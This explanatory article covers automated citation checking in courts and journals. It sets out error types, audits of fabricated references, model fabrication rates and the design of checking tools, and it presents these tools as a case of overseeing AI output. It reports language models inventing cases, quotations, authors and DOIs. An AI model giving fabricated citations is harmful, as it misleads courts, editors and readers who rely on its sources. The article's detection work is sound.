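# Automated citation checking in courts and journals, and what it offers for the oversight of AI

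## What citation checkers look for, and why they are needed

Automated citation checking uses software to compare the citations in a document with records of real court decisions or publications. Law clerks have long checked the cases in briefs by hand, and copy editors have done the same for the references in papers. Demand for software grew with the spread of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluent text but sometimes cite invented sources. A citation to a case or publication that does not exist is a fabricated citation, though many writers call it "hallucinated". A few fabricated citations predate chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to one that came up in a federal case in Puerto Rico in 2009.

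Citation checking also interests people who work on scalable oversight, the study of methods by which people can supervise AI output that is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. A program that checks 300 references and leaves an editor six to review is a small working example, and probably a favourable one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, count citation checking among the easiest problems of its kind because each citation is a separate object, its source either exists or doesn't, and the indexes for looking it up are already available.

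### The parts of a citation

A legal citation gives a case's name and where to find it. For example, the American case that began the current concern about fabricated citations is cited as *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023).

| Part | Here | What a reader can verify with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case name | Mata v. Avianca | That the decision at this address is the one between these parties |
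| Volume | 678 | That the series has such a volume |
| Reporter | F. Supp. 3d | That the series (the *Federal Supplement*, third series) prints decisions of this kind of court |
| First page | 443 | That a decision begins on this page, and which one |
| Pincite | 461 | That the quoted words, or the point relied on, appear on this exact page |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | That the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York decided the case, which bears on how much weight it has elsewhere |
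| Year | 2023 | That the date fits the volume and the decision |

The volume, reporter and first page in a case citation are enough to find the decision. The name, court and year are then partly redundant, so they can be checked against the decision found. In their tests of ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues came across "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so anyone who checked only that a case exists at that location would have missed the error.

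Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers cite those by a database number, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw, a subscription research service.

A scholarly reference has several parts, as in this one for a research letter on fabricated references: Topaz M, Roguin N, Gupta P, Zhang Z, Peltonen L-M. Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers. *The Lancet* 2026; 407 (10541): 1779–1781. DOI 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3.

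The title is the best part of a citation to search for, since few papers share one. A reader can then check whether the named authors wrote a paper with that title. The reader can use the venue, volume and pages to look for the paper in the issue, and the year should match the volume. The DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that links to the publisher's record of the paper.

A working DOI is little evidence that a citation is real until someone checks that the record it leads to matches the rest of the reference. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman, McClure and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health and got 176 citations, of which 35 were fabricated. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated citations. Twelve of these DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles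 on different topics.

The comparison also cannot require every character to match, because a strict matcher would reject some honest references to real papers. When the University of Eastern Finland announced the *Lancet* letter, its page listed the authors as "Maxim Topaza" and "Nir Roguinb", apparently because the small letters that mark an author's affiliation had run into the surnames. The journal also prints 2·5 with a raised dot, where most people type 2.5.

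None of these parts shows whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. Yet Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) write in *Fabricated citations* that each reference implies both that a source exists and that it supports the point. The pincite helps most with checking support, because it narrows the search to a page. References in the sciences usually have no equivalent, so a checker has to search the whole paper.

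### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton, sorted the errors they found in American court filings into five types.

The simplest error is a citation to a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a Nevada case, a self-represented litigant (someone without a lawyer, called "pro se" in US sources) cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In a name mismatch, the citation leads to a real case, but not the one named. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a Pennsylvania appeal, *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, as 2019 WL 1396975, which is the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York.

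An existence check finds both errors. It tests whether a cited source exists and matches the name, authors and identifiers given for it, and a database lookup is enough to run it. For the other three types a checker needs the text of the decision, as the Princeton group explain in a companion post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

One of the three errors is the wrong pincite, which cites the right case but the wrong page. Their courtroom example concerns a missing pincite instead. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without one. To illustrate a wrong pincite, they use an invented example in which page 514 of a decision becomes page 511. Another error is misquotation. A plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* attributed the words "the inherent power to police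 themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*. The decision is real, but it does not contain those words. A quotation check addresses both errors, since it tests whether quoted words appear in the cited source, at the cited page.

The last type is misrepresented content. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had stressed a plaintiff's duty to show the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. *Blackwell* is real and the citation leads to it, but the opinion contains nothing on that point. Catching this requires a support check, a judgement of whether a real source backs the claim it is cited for. Some pincite errors belong here too. If a lawyer paraphrases a source and gives a page, there are no quoted words to match, so somebody has to read the page and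 decide whether it supports the claim.

A single brief can contain several of these. In *Fuller v. Hyde School*, a federal case in Maine from May 2026, the court struck a brief that contained one fabricated case, one false quotation and one misrepresented case.

The list leaves out at least one error that matters a good deal in law. A cited decision may be real, correctly quoted and on point, but a higher court may have since overturned it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, assigns the check for this error to a citator, a service that records whether a decision has since been overturned or weakened.

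People also make citation errors without AI. An appellate brief in *Abbey v. United States*, written before AI chatbots, cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 when the volume is 276. The Princeton post reports more than ten such errors in older briefs. An existence check can fail to distinguish a mistyped digit from an invented case, though courts should treat the two differently.

### Fabricated citations in court

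In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline, filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, sanctioned them and wrote that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'". Hicks recounts that appeals courts have since quoted this line to other lawyers.

The usual measure of what followed is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept since April 2025. At the end of that year it held 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the decisions involve self-represented litigants, but by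 Hicks's count, made a few days earlier, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Some concern the people who decide cases, as when a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that do not exist.

These are counts of decisions, not citations. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, with some exceptions where AI use was only alleged. The counts therefore omit fabricated citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not mention. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easiest to access.

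Charlotin doesn't consider 2,334 a large number. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, so the documented share is tiny. But when the person filing a document doesn't check it, opposing counsel, a clerk or a judge has to. Bloomberg Government describes a brief in Texas in which the only real case was one the other side had supplied. The judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, sits in one of the busiest courts in the country and wrote that it had "scant resources to spare" for hunting down false citations.

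### Fabricated references in the scientific literature

For journals there are two large audits, both from 2026, and they use quite different methods.

The *Lancet* letter by Topaz and colleagues covers about 2.5 million papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. The group took the 97.1 million references that they could verify by an identifier and compared the record behind each identifier with the reference printed in the citing paper. Where the two differed, they filtered out likely false alarms and then searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They called the mismatch a reference error if they found the title under another identifier, and called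 the reference fabricated if they couldn't find the title at all. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) notes that they also used AI to separate real fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two. At the other extreme, 60% of the 30 verified references in a 2025 article on a urological surgery technique were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the article's narrow topic and was credited to real urologists.

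CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%, so perhaps one in eleven of its findings is wrong. The group did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, and references without identifiers were excluded. Practical Neurology lists both limitations. The group also could not determine what caused the fabrications. Chatbots are the obvious explanation, but "paper mills", businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, may account for some of the rise.

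Zhao and colleagues gathered 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before or without peer review, and from a sample of PubMed Central. They searched for every title in a large index and matched 95.1% of them. They removed items that were not academic works from the remainder, extracted the titles again, and finally tried Google Scholar. Some references still matched nothing, for ordinary reasons such as garbled formatting or an obscure source. The researchers did not try to identify which individual references were fabricated.

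The share of unmatched references was roughly flat until late 2022, before language models were in wide use. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the error rate of their own pipeline. To estimate the number of fabricated references in a given month, they subtract it from that month's unmatched share and multiply the excess by the number of references. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the calculation to December gives an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025.

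The two audits give very different estimates for PubMed Central, the one archive they both cover. Papers in the second sample average about 51 references, so an excess of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* figure for the end of 2025 is 51 per 10,000. Part of the gap must come from the references without identifiers, close to a quarter of the total, which Topaz's group excluded; an invented reference is probably more likely than a real one to lack an identifier. Part may come from the subtraction, because the excess would also include the effect of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, based on individual cases that can be inspected. The larger figure may well be closer to the true total, but nobody can list the individual references behind it. Both audits show a steep rise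 from 2024.

Peer review does not seem to remove many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

### Whether newer models fabricate less

Early chatbots often fabricated citations. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) pooled six studies and found that 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. Liu and colleagues set out to test whether the problem shrinks in law as models improve.

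They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default model for free users at the time. The prompts asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the group looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American opinions. A citation failed if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference given. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed. The lowest failure rate was 1.23%, for an early GPT-4o model from mid-2024. The rate for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was higher at 6.57%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

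Assuming for simplicity that errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at an error rate of 1.23%, and about a 74% chance at 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

Newer models have replaced those eight, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current ones. The problem also extends beyond free chatbots. Charlotin lists a California case from April 2026 with three fabricated citations in which the tool was Protégé, a LexisNexis product for lawyers.

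The newer evidence is indirect. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools. The decline casts doubt on the claim by Liu and colleagues that the problem will not correct itself. They based that claim partly on a chart of cumulative cases, a total that can't fall even when there are fewer new cases each quarter.

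A real decline seems likely, but its size is uncertain. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for the years before 2026, yet the database held only 712 when 2025 ended. If the quarterly figures are based on the date of decision, more than 200 older decisions were added after 2025 ended, and the figures for recent quarters will probably grow as well.

The mix of errors may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A checker that only confirms that a cited case exists would miss these errors.

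### How to score a checker

A flag is a checker's warning that a citation may be wrong. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it measures how far a user can trust a flag. Recall is the share of bad citations that the checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good citations that the checker flags, and a higher rate means more needless work for honest authors.

A small test by Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, shows that tools with about the same precision can differ widely in recall and false-positive rate. They ran five free tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 71 of them good and 33 with some problem. RefChecker flagged 68 references, 32 of them correctly. Its recall was 32 out of 33, or 97%, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good references, a false-positive rate of 51%. HalluCiteChecker flagged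 38, 18 of them correctly, for a recall of 55% and a false-positive rate of 28%. Both had a precision of about 47%. Nearly a third of the references in this test were bad. Far fewer are bad in an ordinary reference list, so the precision of either tool would be much lower there if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

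## Checking that a cited source exists

To check that a cited source exists, the software extracts the citations from a document, splits each one into fields such as author, title and year, and looks up any identifier it finds. If that fails, it searches by title. It then compares the record it has found with the citation and assigns an outcome. A mistake in an early step often makes a real citation look fabricated.

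### Extracting the citations

American case citations are fairly easy to extract because they follow a fixed pattern of volume, reporter and page. Cushman, Dahl and Lissner (2021) describe eyecite, a free program that compares a text with thousands of such patterns. For each case citation it returns the volume, reporter, page, pincite, court and year, but it has to guess the parties' names because nothing marks where the lawyer's sentence stops and the case name starts. The developers estimate that eyecite recognises 99.9977% of the 55 million citations from which they built the patterns. Most of those presumably came from judges and their clerks, so the program probably does worse on a brief by someone without a lawyer. It recognises only American citations.

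Reference lists in papers are messier, because every journal has its own style and most papers circulate as PDF files, from which software has to reconstruct the text. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) handles this in two stages. A PDF reader extracts the text, finds the reference section by rules of thumb and rejoins entries split by a line or page break. A small neural network then labels the words of each entry as title, author, date or one of 15 other fields. The whole check takes about seven seconds per paper on a MacBook Pro, including six to read the PDF.

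Other tools use a language model to parse citations, which handles odd formats better but is less predictable. The reference checker on the AtomGPT website works this way. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detector* that the checker can split the same citation differently on two runs, which sometimes changes the verdict.

### Looking up identifiers

Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, runs the main free service for looking up citations in American law. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, announced it as a guardrail for people who generate legal text with AI. The API is meant for developers, whose programs can query it directly. Everyone else can use a web page, which Hicks notes can check only one citation at a time.

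A program can send the API up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages. Eyecite extracts the citations and corrects reporter abbreviations, changing "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". The service then looks for each combination of volume, reporter and page among the 18 million citations in CourtListener. Free Law Project's documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, lists five possible results, numbered like HTTP status codes.

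| Code | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | CourtListener has the citation | 576 U.S. 644, which is *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | More than one decision fits | 1 H. 150, where "H." can stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports |
| 400 | It looks like a citation, but there is no such reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The form is valid, but CourtListener has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
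| 429 | The service did not look it up | Any citation after the 250th in one request |

Code 200 means only that a case exists at the citation, because the lookup ignores the case name. If a brief cited an invented case as 576 U.S. 644, the API should still return 200, together with the record of *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The checker's developer has to add a comparison of names, and eyecite's guess at the parties is useful for this. The API may also return 404 for a real decision that is missing from CourtListener. It doesn't look up statutes, law-journal articles or short forms such as *id.* and *supra*.

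For papers, the usual identifiers are the DOI and the number that arXiv, the preprint server, gives each paper. Here too, the checker has to compare the paper it finds with the one the citation describes. In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) examined 423 faulty citations from real papers and could not identify a real source for 171 of them. Thirty-nine of the 171 gave an arXiv number. Thirty-five of those numbers were valid, but none led to a paper with the cited title.

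### Searching by title

When a citation has no identifier, or the identifier leads nowhere useful, the checker searches an index for the title. An exact match would be too strict, so most tools measure how similar two titles are with the Levenshtein ratio, which Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, defines as

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here lev(a, b) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn title a into title b, and |a| and |b| are the titles' lengths in characters.

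The full title of the 2023 paper *Self-Refine* is "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", which has 52 characters, including spaces. If a reference adds "with GPT-4" to the end, that takes 11 insertions, including the space before "with", and the title grows to 63 characters. The similarity is then 1 − 11/63, or about 83%.

Whether a title similarity of 83% counts as a match depends on the tool. HalluCiteChecker requires 90%, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) requires 85%. CheckIfExist has a scoring rule for references with a good title but doubtful authors, which counts a title as good above 80%.

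No similarity threshold works for every pair of titles. The invented titles "A survey of large language models in physics" and "A survey of large language models in finance" would belong to different papers, but only six of their 44 characters differ, which makes them 86% similar. To handle such cases, İlter also requires every substantive word of the cited title to have a close counterpart in the title found. "Physics" has none in the other title, so the match fails.

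HalluCiteChecker compares only titles. Its developers, Sakai and colleagues, argue that titles are the most dependable field, since references shorten author lists to "et al.", abbreviate venues and often omit DOIs. They designed it to run on a laptop without an internet connection or generative AI, because conferences restrict what reviewers may do with confidential manuscripts. By default it searches stored copies of three indexes (the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP) that mostly cover computing and neighbouring fields. Because it ignores every field but the title, it fails to flag a reference that has a real title but invented authors.

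### Comparing authors and venues

Invented authors seem to be the most common sign of a bad reference. Tong and colleagues identified the real source behind 252 of their 423 citations, and in 185 of these only the authors were wrong. Neralla and colleagues found something similar when they ran the AtomGPT checker on 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Among the 28 references it rated "partial", its middle verdict, the average similarity to a real paper was 94 out of 100 for titles and 8 for authors.

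CheckIfExist, a free web tool, does compare authors. The user pastes in references, so there is no PDF to read. The tool asks Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for papers, for its three best matches, and turns to a second index, Semantic Scholar, if Crossref has none. When the best match scores below 70 or something about it looks wrong, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists in all three. If the title is more than 80% similar but the author similarity is below 90%, the confidence score is

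confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

A perfect title with half the authors right thus gets 75, before some further deductions.

Two details of this design could hurt honest authors. Author similarity is the share of surnames in the database record that also appear in the reference. If this definition is applied literally, a correct reference to a ten-author paper that names one author and adds "et al." matches one surname in ten and scores 55. The published pseudocode also labels an author "potentially fabricated" if any one of the three databases omits the name, and incomplete author lists are common in such databases.

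The AtomGPT checker calculates author similarity the other way round, as the share of cited authors who appear in the record, so shortening the author list with "et al." doesn't lower the score. Its overall score weights the title at 60%, the authors at 25% and the venue at 15%, and it labels references scoring below 60 "likely hallucinated". These weights look wrong to me, given its developers' own results.

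A perfect title match alone gives a reference 60 points, which is enough to avoid the worst verdict even if all the listed authors are wrong.

### Separating missing data from contradictions

CiteAnchor, Tong and colleagues' system, is designed around the difference between a record that contradicts a citation and one that merely lacks the information. It also searches differently for different kinds of source. It sorts most citations by fixed cues, such as an ISBN or edition number, which suggests a book, or a GitHub address, which suggests software. It uses a language model to sort the rest.

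For a paper, CiteAnchor follows the identifiers and queries scholarly indexes. It searches Google Scholar and Google only if those produce no plausible record. For a book, it also searches Google Books and allows for differences between editions. For a web page, it starts with the cited address, or with an archived copy if the page is gone. When a search fails, it retries with fewer fields, such as the title alone, in case a wrong author name prevented a match with the right paper. In a test on 3,356 citations, it revised the query for 350, and 87% needed no paid web search.

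CiteAnchor then marks each field as a match, a conflict or missing. It marks a field as missing when the evidence is too thin to settle the point, such as a record with no year or a partial author list. It requires stronger evidence to mark a conflict over authors. If only an aggregator such as OpenAlex disagrees with the citation, the system checks a primary source such as Crossref or arXiv where it can. Extra names in the citation count as a conflict only if two independent records omit them. Fixed rules settled 80% of the citations in the test. For the rest, a language model judged each disputed record three times, and the system used the majority judgment.

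The system finally gives two verdicts, one on whether the citation is valid and one on which real work, if any, the author meant. Two of the group's cases show why these need to be separate. One reference cites ATOM3D, a real paper on molecules, but seven of the ten authors it lists are not among the paper's 13. CiteAnchor labels the citation fake and supplies the correct reference. The other reference cites "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" by Chen Zhu and others, with an arXiv number that belongs to a study of web search. The title appears on web pages that repeat the citation, but not in any bibliographic record. CiteAnchor labels this citation fake too and offers no replacement.

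"Fake" here therefore covers both fabricated citations and citations of real papers with badly wrong details. An editor would probably want to treat the two cases differently, and the second verdict makes that possible. Separating the steps also seems to improve detection. When the group had the language model decide everything at once from the same records, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.841 to 0.643.

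### İlter's re-audit of 50 surveys

A citation checker can make far more errors than there are fabrications for it to find. In January 2026, İlter, of Bakırçay University, reported that 939 citations, 17.0% of those in 50 recent survey papers on language models, could not be matched to any source, and called them "phantoms". After a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data and in November published a second version that withdraws the result.

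One cause was the pattern the software used to recognise DOIs. It matched "10.", some digits and a slash, followed by the longest possible run of letters, digits, dots, colons and slashes. Extracting text from a PDF often removes the space after a DOI, so the DOI runs into the next words, typically "URL" and a web address. The software treated the whole string as one identifier, failed to resolve it and recorded the DOI as invented. Of the 154 citations it had classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had been cut short.

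The software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 contain 3,079 references, a third of the total. The first version still presented its results as covering all 50 papers, and its paper-by-paper figures counted those 16 as having no phantoms. It also gave the study period as 16 months, although the papers span four and a half months.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the LaTeX source files that arXiv distributes instead of extracting them from PDFs. This produced 9,281 references from all 50 papers. The new DOI pattern stops at spaces, commas and brackets, and discards fragments. The software looked up each reference in the DOI system, arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex as needed, and compared titles at every stage.

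The most important change in the new rules is that a failed lookup never counts as evidence that a work does not exist. A lookup can fail because a server is down, or because it refuses automated requests, as the computer-science index DBLP did during this study. The outcome is "not found" only if every lookup was completed and no record reached 50% similarity. If a lookup failed and nothing else settled the matter, the outcome is "not checked". The AtomGPT checker lacks this safeguard. Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that it can give a reference a score of zero when Semantic Scholar is too busy to respond, which puts the reference among the likely hallucinations.

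The software verified 8,645 references, or 93.1%. Another 41 cited real works but gave a faulty identifier, and 269 either cited web pages, software and similar items or could not be checked. The remaining 326 went through a second search that also compared authors, and were then judged by hand.

| What the 326 references turned out to be | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Real works, as cited or under a later title | 189 |
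| Web pages, reports, theses and similar material | 79 |
| Real works missing from the indexes searched | 19 |
| Real works whose entries were damaged | 18 |
| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real works with an altered title or author name | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Thirteen of the 9,012 checkable references were fabricated, a rate of 0.14%, which is less than a hundredth of the original figure. None of the 13 was among the 939 supposed phantoms. The new software automatically verified 652 of those 939 as real works, and another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing.

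The 0.14% figure also has problems. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the formula treats references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications come from two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would be about 0.02%. A different sample of 50 could easily have given a much higher or lower rate, so the result doesn't seriously conflict with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.39% for all of arXiv. No independent second reader checked the decisions made by hand. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped prepare them, and 280 of the 326 were based on the record already found and general knowledge of the literature, without a new search.

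A more serious gap is that the audit compared authors only for the 326 leftover references. It verified the other 8,645 by their titles, so a real title with invented authors would have passed. This may well have happened with *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), the survey with the most fabrications in the audit. It lists a paper called "Qorgau" twice, at the same conference and under titles that differ by one word. The two author lists share only the surname Goloburda, with different first names. The titles are about 94% similar, so the audit's rules would verify both entries. The rate of 0.14% is therefore better read as a minimum.

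### A chimeric reference, step by step

Nine of the 13 fabrications are what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine individually plausible parts of real publications into a description of one that does not exist. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) credits a system called Scideator to "George Smith and Lisa Huang". Scideator is real, but it is the work of Radensky and five colleagues, and *SCI-IDEA* (2025) cites it correctly, with a different subtitle. Two chimeric references carry the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort, so a program that checks only whether the number exists would pass them. One of the two cites Self-Refine with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

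The survey with the two Qorgau entries also contains a chimeric reference that is easy to trace because the real paper is in the same list. The false entry, credited to Lin, Chen and Liu, is "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming code-mixing dilemmas in multilingual spoken language understanding". The real paper is "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming code-mixing dilemma in cross-lingual transfer for information retrieval", by Do, Lee and Hwang. Both are listed under the 2024 meeting of NAACL, a conference on language technology.

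| Step | What the checker finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction and parsing | A complete entry in the correct format | Passes |
| Form of the identifier | The right form and publisher prefix for the conference | Passes |
| Venue and year | A real conference, which did publish a paper called ContrastiveMix that year | Passes |
| Title | 36 edits over 98 characters, so 63% similar | Unclear |
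| Authors | None of the three names matches | Fails |
| Volume and pages | Long papers, 5984–6000, where the real paper is in the short papers, 197–204 | Fails |

The result depends on the tool. HalluCiteChecker should flag the reference, because 63% is well below its 90% threshold. The re-audit's rules would make it a "partial match", a category for titles that are between 50% and 85% similar, which mostly holds real papers with small discrepancies. Eight of the 13 fabrications were in that category. The other five were among the 49 references that the software had marked as not found or as having an identifier for a different work, so an editor who reviewed only those 49 would have missed the other eight. CiteAnchor would probably label the reference fake and offer no replacement, since neither the title nor the authors match closely enough.

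Comparing authors exposes the ContrastiveMix entry only if the title search has already found the real paper. In the re-audit, the comparison flagged 67 suspect references with similar titles and different authors, but only two of the nine chimeric references were among them. Five others had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work, and İlter identified them by reading the entries.

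It is unclear whether a language model produced these references. An author working from memory or a reference manager with bad data could also have produced them. The strongest hint of a language model is that "Sparsh Kumar" and "Akshat Kumar" appear as co-authors on two unrelated entries in the survey. One entry is a distorted version of a real paper, and İlter found no trace of the paper cited in the other.

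## Checking quotations, page numbers and whether the source supports the claim

Checking that cited sources exist gives only an upper bound on how many citations are reliable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined the references that ChatGPT-5 supplied for orthopaedic treatment guidelines and found that 49.34% had fully correct details. It did not test whether the cited papers supported the recommendations.

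Checking a quotation, a page number or whether a source supports a claim requires the full text, because the disputed sentence may be 40 pages into the document. Existence checkers such as *CiteCheck* (2026) leave these checks to other tools. A program that does them has to fetch the text after finding the record, and to check a page number it also needs to know where each printed page begins.

### Matching quoted words

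The basic quotation check is a string search. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict and a normalised version, used to test quotations that language models had supplied as evidence when labelling genomics experiments. The strict test ignores capitalisation, collapses runs of spaces and line breaks, and looks for the quotation as one unbroken string. The normalised test also deletes every character that is not a letter or a digit.

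Normalisation helps because source texts are rarely clean. Extracting text from a PDF can turn a hyphen into a dash or split a word across two lines, and the normalised test ignores both changes. It can't help when scanning software misreads "modern" as "modem". It also creates errors, because removing the decimal point makes "1.5 mg" match "15 mg".

A checker can allow for misread letters by accepting near matches, as most tools do for titles, but this is riskier with quotations. Liu and colleagues at Princeton found that a brief in *Loveridge v. Hall*, written before AI chatbots, quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the source has "jurisdiction of all civil proceedings". The two phrases are 92% similar by the formula used for titles, so a checker with a 90% threshold would pass the misquotation.

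Lawyers also mark their changes to quotations, with square brackets around a changed word and an ellipsis for an omission. Liu and colleagues included rules for this in the instructions for their checking agent, a language model that can call search tools. Only words inside quotation marks count as quoted. If a quotation begins "[W]here Congress explicitly enumerates certain exceptions", the agent should drop the bracketed word and search for a short, distinctive part of the rest. Text may be missing where there is an ellipsis, but everything on either side of it must appear in the opinion.

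A misleading quotation can satisfy all of these rules. Suppose a court wrote "the judge may not, in such a case, impose a fee" and a lawyer quotes it as "the judge may ... impose a fee". Both fragments match the original and are in the right order, but the ellipsis has removed the word "not". Brackets cause the same problem, since they can hold a harmless capital letter or a word that changes the meaning. Somebody has to read the original to decide whether the alteration is fair.

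Some mismatches are also hard to classify. The Princeton group had to decide whether "fact checking" and "factchecking" count as different words. It credited systems that flagged such variations and didn't penalize those that missed them.

### Finding the page

Online opinions often run as continuous text, with markers to show where each printed page began. In the Princeton system, "[page 846]" means that everything up to the next marker is on page 846. The software removes the markers before it searches, so it can find a quotation that runs over a page break, and then reports the page or pages where the match falls. If a match covers two pages, citing either is correct. If the quotation appears only on a page other than the one cited, the agent has to report an error, even though the wording is accurate.

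The page map must also match the series the lawyer cited. *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* begins at page 100 in one series (558 U.S. 100) and at page 599 in another (130 S. Ct. 599), so the same sentence has a different pincite in each.

Some copies of opinions have no page markers. For these, the agent is instructed to judge only the quotation and not report a pincite error. This prevents false alarms, but the agent's final answer lists only errors, so a reader can't tell whether a pincite passed or couldn't be checked.

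### Judging support

To check a paraphrase, the software has to compare meanings, and most recent systems use a language model for this. The software first isolates the claim, which in a brief is usually in the same sentence as the citation or the one before. It then gives the model relevant passages from the source, or the whole source if it fits, and asks whether the text supports the claim. Many systems use the three categories of natural language inference, a standard task in language research: the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

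Requiring the model to copy out the passage it relied on can make its answer easier to review, and a string match can then confirm that the passage appears in the source. In the genomics study by Rogic and colleagues, more than 98% of the quotations from each of four models matched the source after normalisation, although GPT-4o and Claude Haiku were noticeably worse at copying text verbatim.

A model can quote a source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For one experiment, GPT-4o gave the mouse strain as FVB/NJ, although the only strain in the text was FVB. Its supporting quotation correctly contained FVB, so a curator who compared the two could quickly see the mistake.

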